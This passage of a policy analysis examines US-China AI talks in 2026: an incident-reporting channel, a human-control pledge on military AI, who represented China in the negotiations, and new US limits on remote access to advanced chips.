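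He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026) covers the meeting as a round of trade talks and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Bessent gave AI more weight. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) quotes him claiming a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". The officials discussed how to set up a formal dialogue. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they also discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

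Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published account of the result. The two texts are nearly identical, but the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the State Council said "in November".

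The difference in names matters because the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but a day later the Chinese government was still writing "AI". This is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one of the two governments has described.

Each government described the incident channel in one sentence, without defining an incident or naming the agency that will send and receive the warnings. In China, that agency could be the CAC, the foreign ministry or the MSS, and the choice would be good evidence of who is gaining influence. If the MSS runs the channel, a security agency will control one of the few official links between the two countries on AI risk. If the CAC runs it, foreign safety officials will have regular contact with a body that tests models.

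Trump had told reporters that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chinese officials who favoured common rules gained a forum and a channel, but not Trump's support for such rules.

### What came out of Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. In May he had spoken mainly of keeping models away from dangerous groups. Testing is much closer to what Chinese scientists had been asking for.

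Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

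Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, this goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

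Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control but did not mention a military agreement. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a term that could exclude a single drone choosing its own target. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both leaders appear to support human control in principle, but the military pledge rests on Bessent's account.

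Neither Xinhua's report nor the interview that AsiaOne describes mentions the exchange between officials that both governments had promised for November.

Xi gave the relationship unusual personal support. He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An official in Beijing who wanted to end the AI talks would now have to argue against a policy that Xi has personally and publicly backed.

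### Who spoke for China

| Occasion in 2026 | For China | For the United States | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May, preparations | Liao Min, vice finance minister, reportedly | Bessent | Proposed agenda |
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Xi | Trump | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| New York, 20 September | He Lifeng, vice premier | Bessent and Greer | Discussion of a dialogue and early warnings |
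| Washington, 23–25 September | Xi | Trump | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi | Trump | Support for human control; a military pledge, by Bessent's account |

None of the people named as representing China runs a body that tests models, such as the CAC, MIIT's academy or the laboratories in CnAISDA. Xinhua named only the head of the delegation in New York, so officials from these bodies may have attended with He. But the list Beijing published in 2024 included the CAC and MIIT.

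The American side had the same gap, because the Treasury does not test models either. The government's centre for testing them is part of the Commerce Department.

He Lifeng's role in the talks is easy to explain without any struggle in Beijing. The White House's May 2025 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, already named him as China's representative in trade talks with Bessent and Greer. That December, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (Xin, 2025) described him as China's lead on economic and trade affairs with the United States. The three men had worked together for more than a year when AI was added to their agenda.

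Washington probably chose its negotiator first. By early May, Bessent was reportedly in charge of the American preparations and Beijing had not yet named anyone. If Beijing then picked the official who normally deals with him, American policy did affect who handles AI talks for China, but through Trump's choice of negotiator rather than through hostility. If Trump had given the job to the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry might well have led China's side again.

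The arrangement could still give some people in Beijing more say. He Lifeng used to head the NDRC, which reportedly oversees CnAISDA. If he needs advice on AI risk before the next round, he may ask his old agency and, through it, CnAISDA's scientists. He Lifeng also has both power and experience talking to Americans, a combination Sheehan found rare in Chinese AI policy, though He's experience is in trade.

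So far there is no public sign of such a gain. Beijing has not announced a new mandate, office or budget connected with the dialogue. The commerce ministry published its list of AI export controls in October, but it began that work before the New York meeting. He has no obvious authority over the CAC, which answers to Cai Qi, or over the armed forces, which answer to a separate Party commission. He could not promise on his own that the CAC would share test results or that the military would keep humans in charge of its weapons.

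The foreign ministry seems to have lost the most influence. One of its department heads led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, but trade officials have been the visible negotiators in 2026. Some of the ministry's diplomats had worked closely with the safety experts at Tsinghua. The security agencies have not gained from this change, although the hardening claim predicts that they would.

Combining AI with trade gives the officials a reason to keep meeting even when the AI talks produce little. It also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and its extension may depend on the presidents' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

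Bessent's plan to compare testing methods should show whether the dialogue is becoming more than a part of the trade talks. Although a vice premier can discuss whether to exchange the methods, only people who test models can explain them. If the CAC or CnAISDA's laboratories send specialists to the next round, the talks will have given those institutions work they can show their superiors.

### Chips in overseas data centres

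Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. Sellers now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

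Earlier controls had mostly covered chip shipments to China. A Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in another country and train a model on them over the internet. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model had alarmed American policymakers in July. The company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

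The rule may also disrupt Beijing's plan for ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. If overseas computing becomes scarce, officials will have to allow in more Nvidia chips or ask companies to make do with domestic ones. Relying on domestic chips would please advocates of self-reliance, who can now argue that renting American chips abroad was no safer than buying them.

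Bessent told CNBC that remote access had been "curtailed". He also spoke of a "paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200. That phrase is misleading because Chinese companies wanted more of these chips than Beijing would let in.

China protested about export controls in Geneva, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent recorded a similar protest about the rule at the meeting. Xi may have raised the matter in private, or left it to He and the trade officials. As host of a regional summit, Xi also had reason to avoid a public quarrel. Or Beijing may expect so little relief on chips that it has stopped asking for it in AI talks.

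Combining talks with tighter controls, as McGuire advised, has therefore not yet ended the dialogue. His prediction that China would use the talks to demand concessions is harder to judge, because the public accounts of 2026 contain no such demand and few details of what officials discussed. Xi was willing to talk about AI risk while Washington tightened some controls, but Washington had also licensed the H200, extended the trade truce and proposed tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods. He might not have been willing without those offers.

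The timing of the rule may matter more at lower levels of the Chinese government. Officials who share the fear Sun described can point out that Washington restricted Chinese AI on security grounds the same day its president discussed AI safety in Shenzhen. Anyone in Beijing who wants to send engineers to the next round and let them explain how Chinese companies test their models will have to answer that argument.
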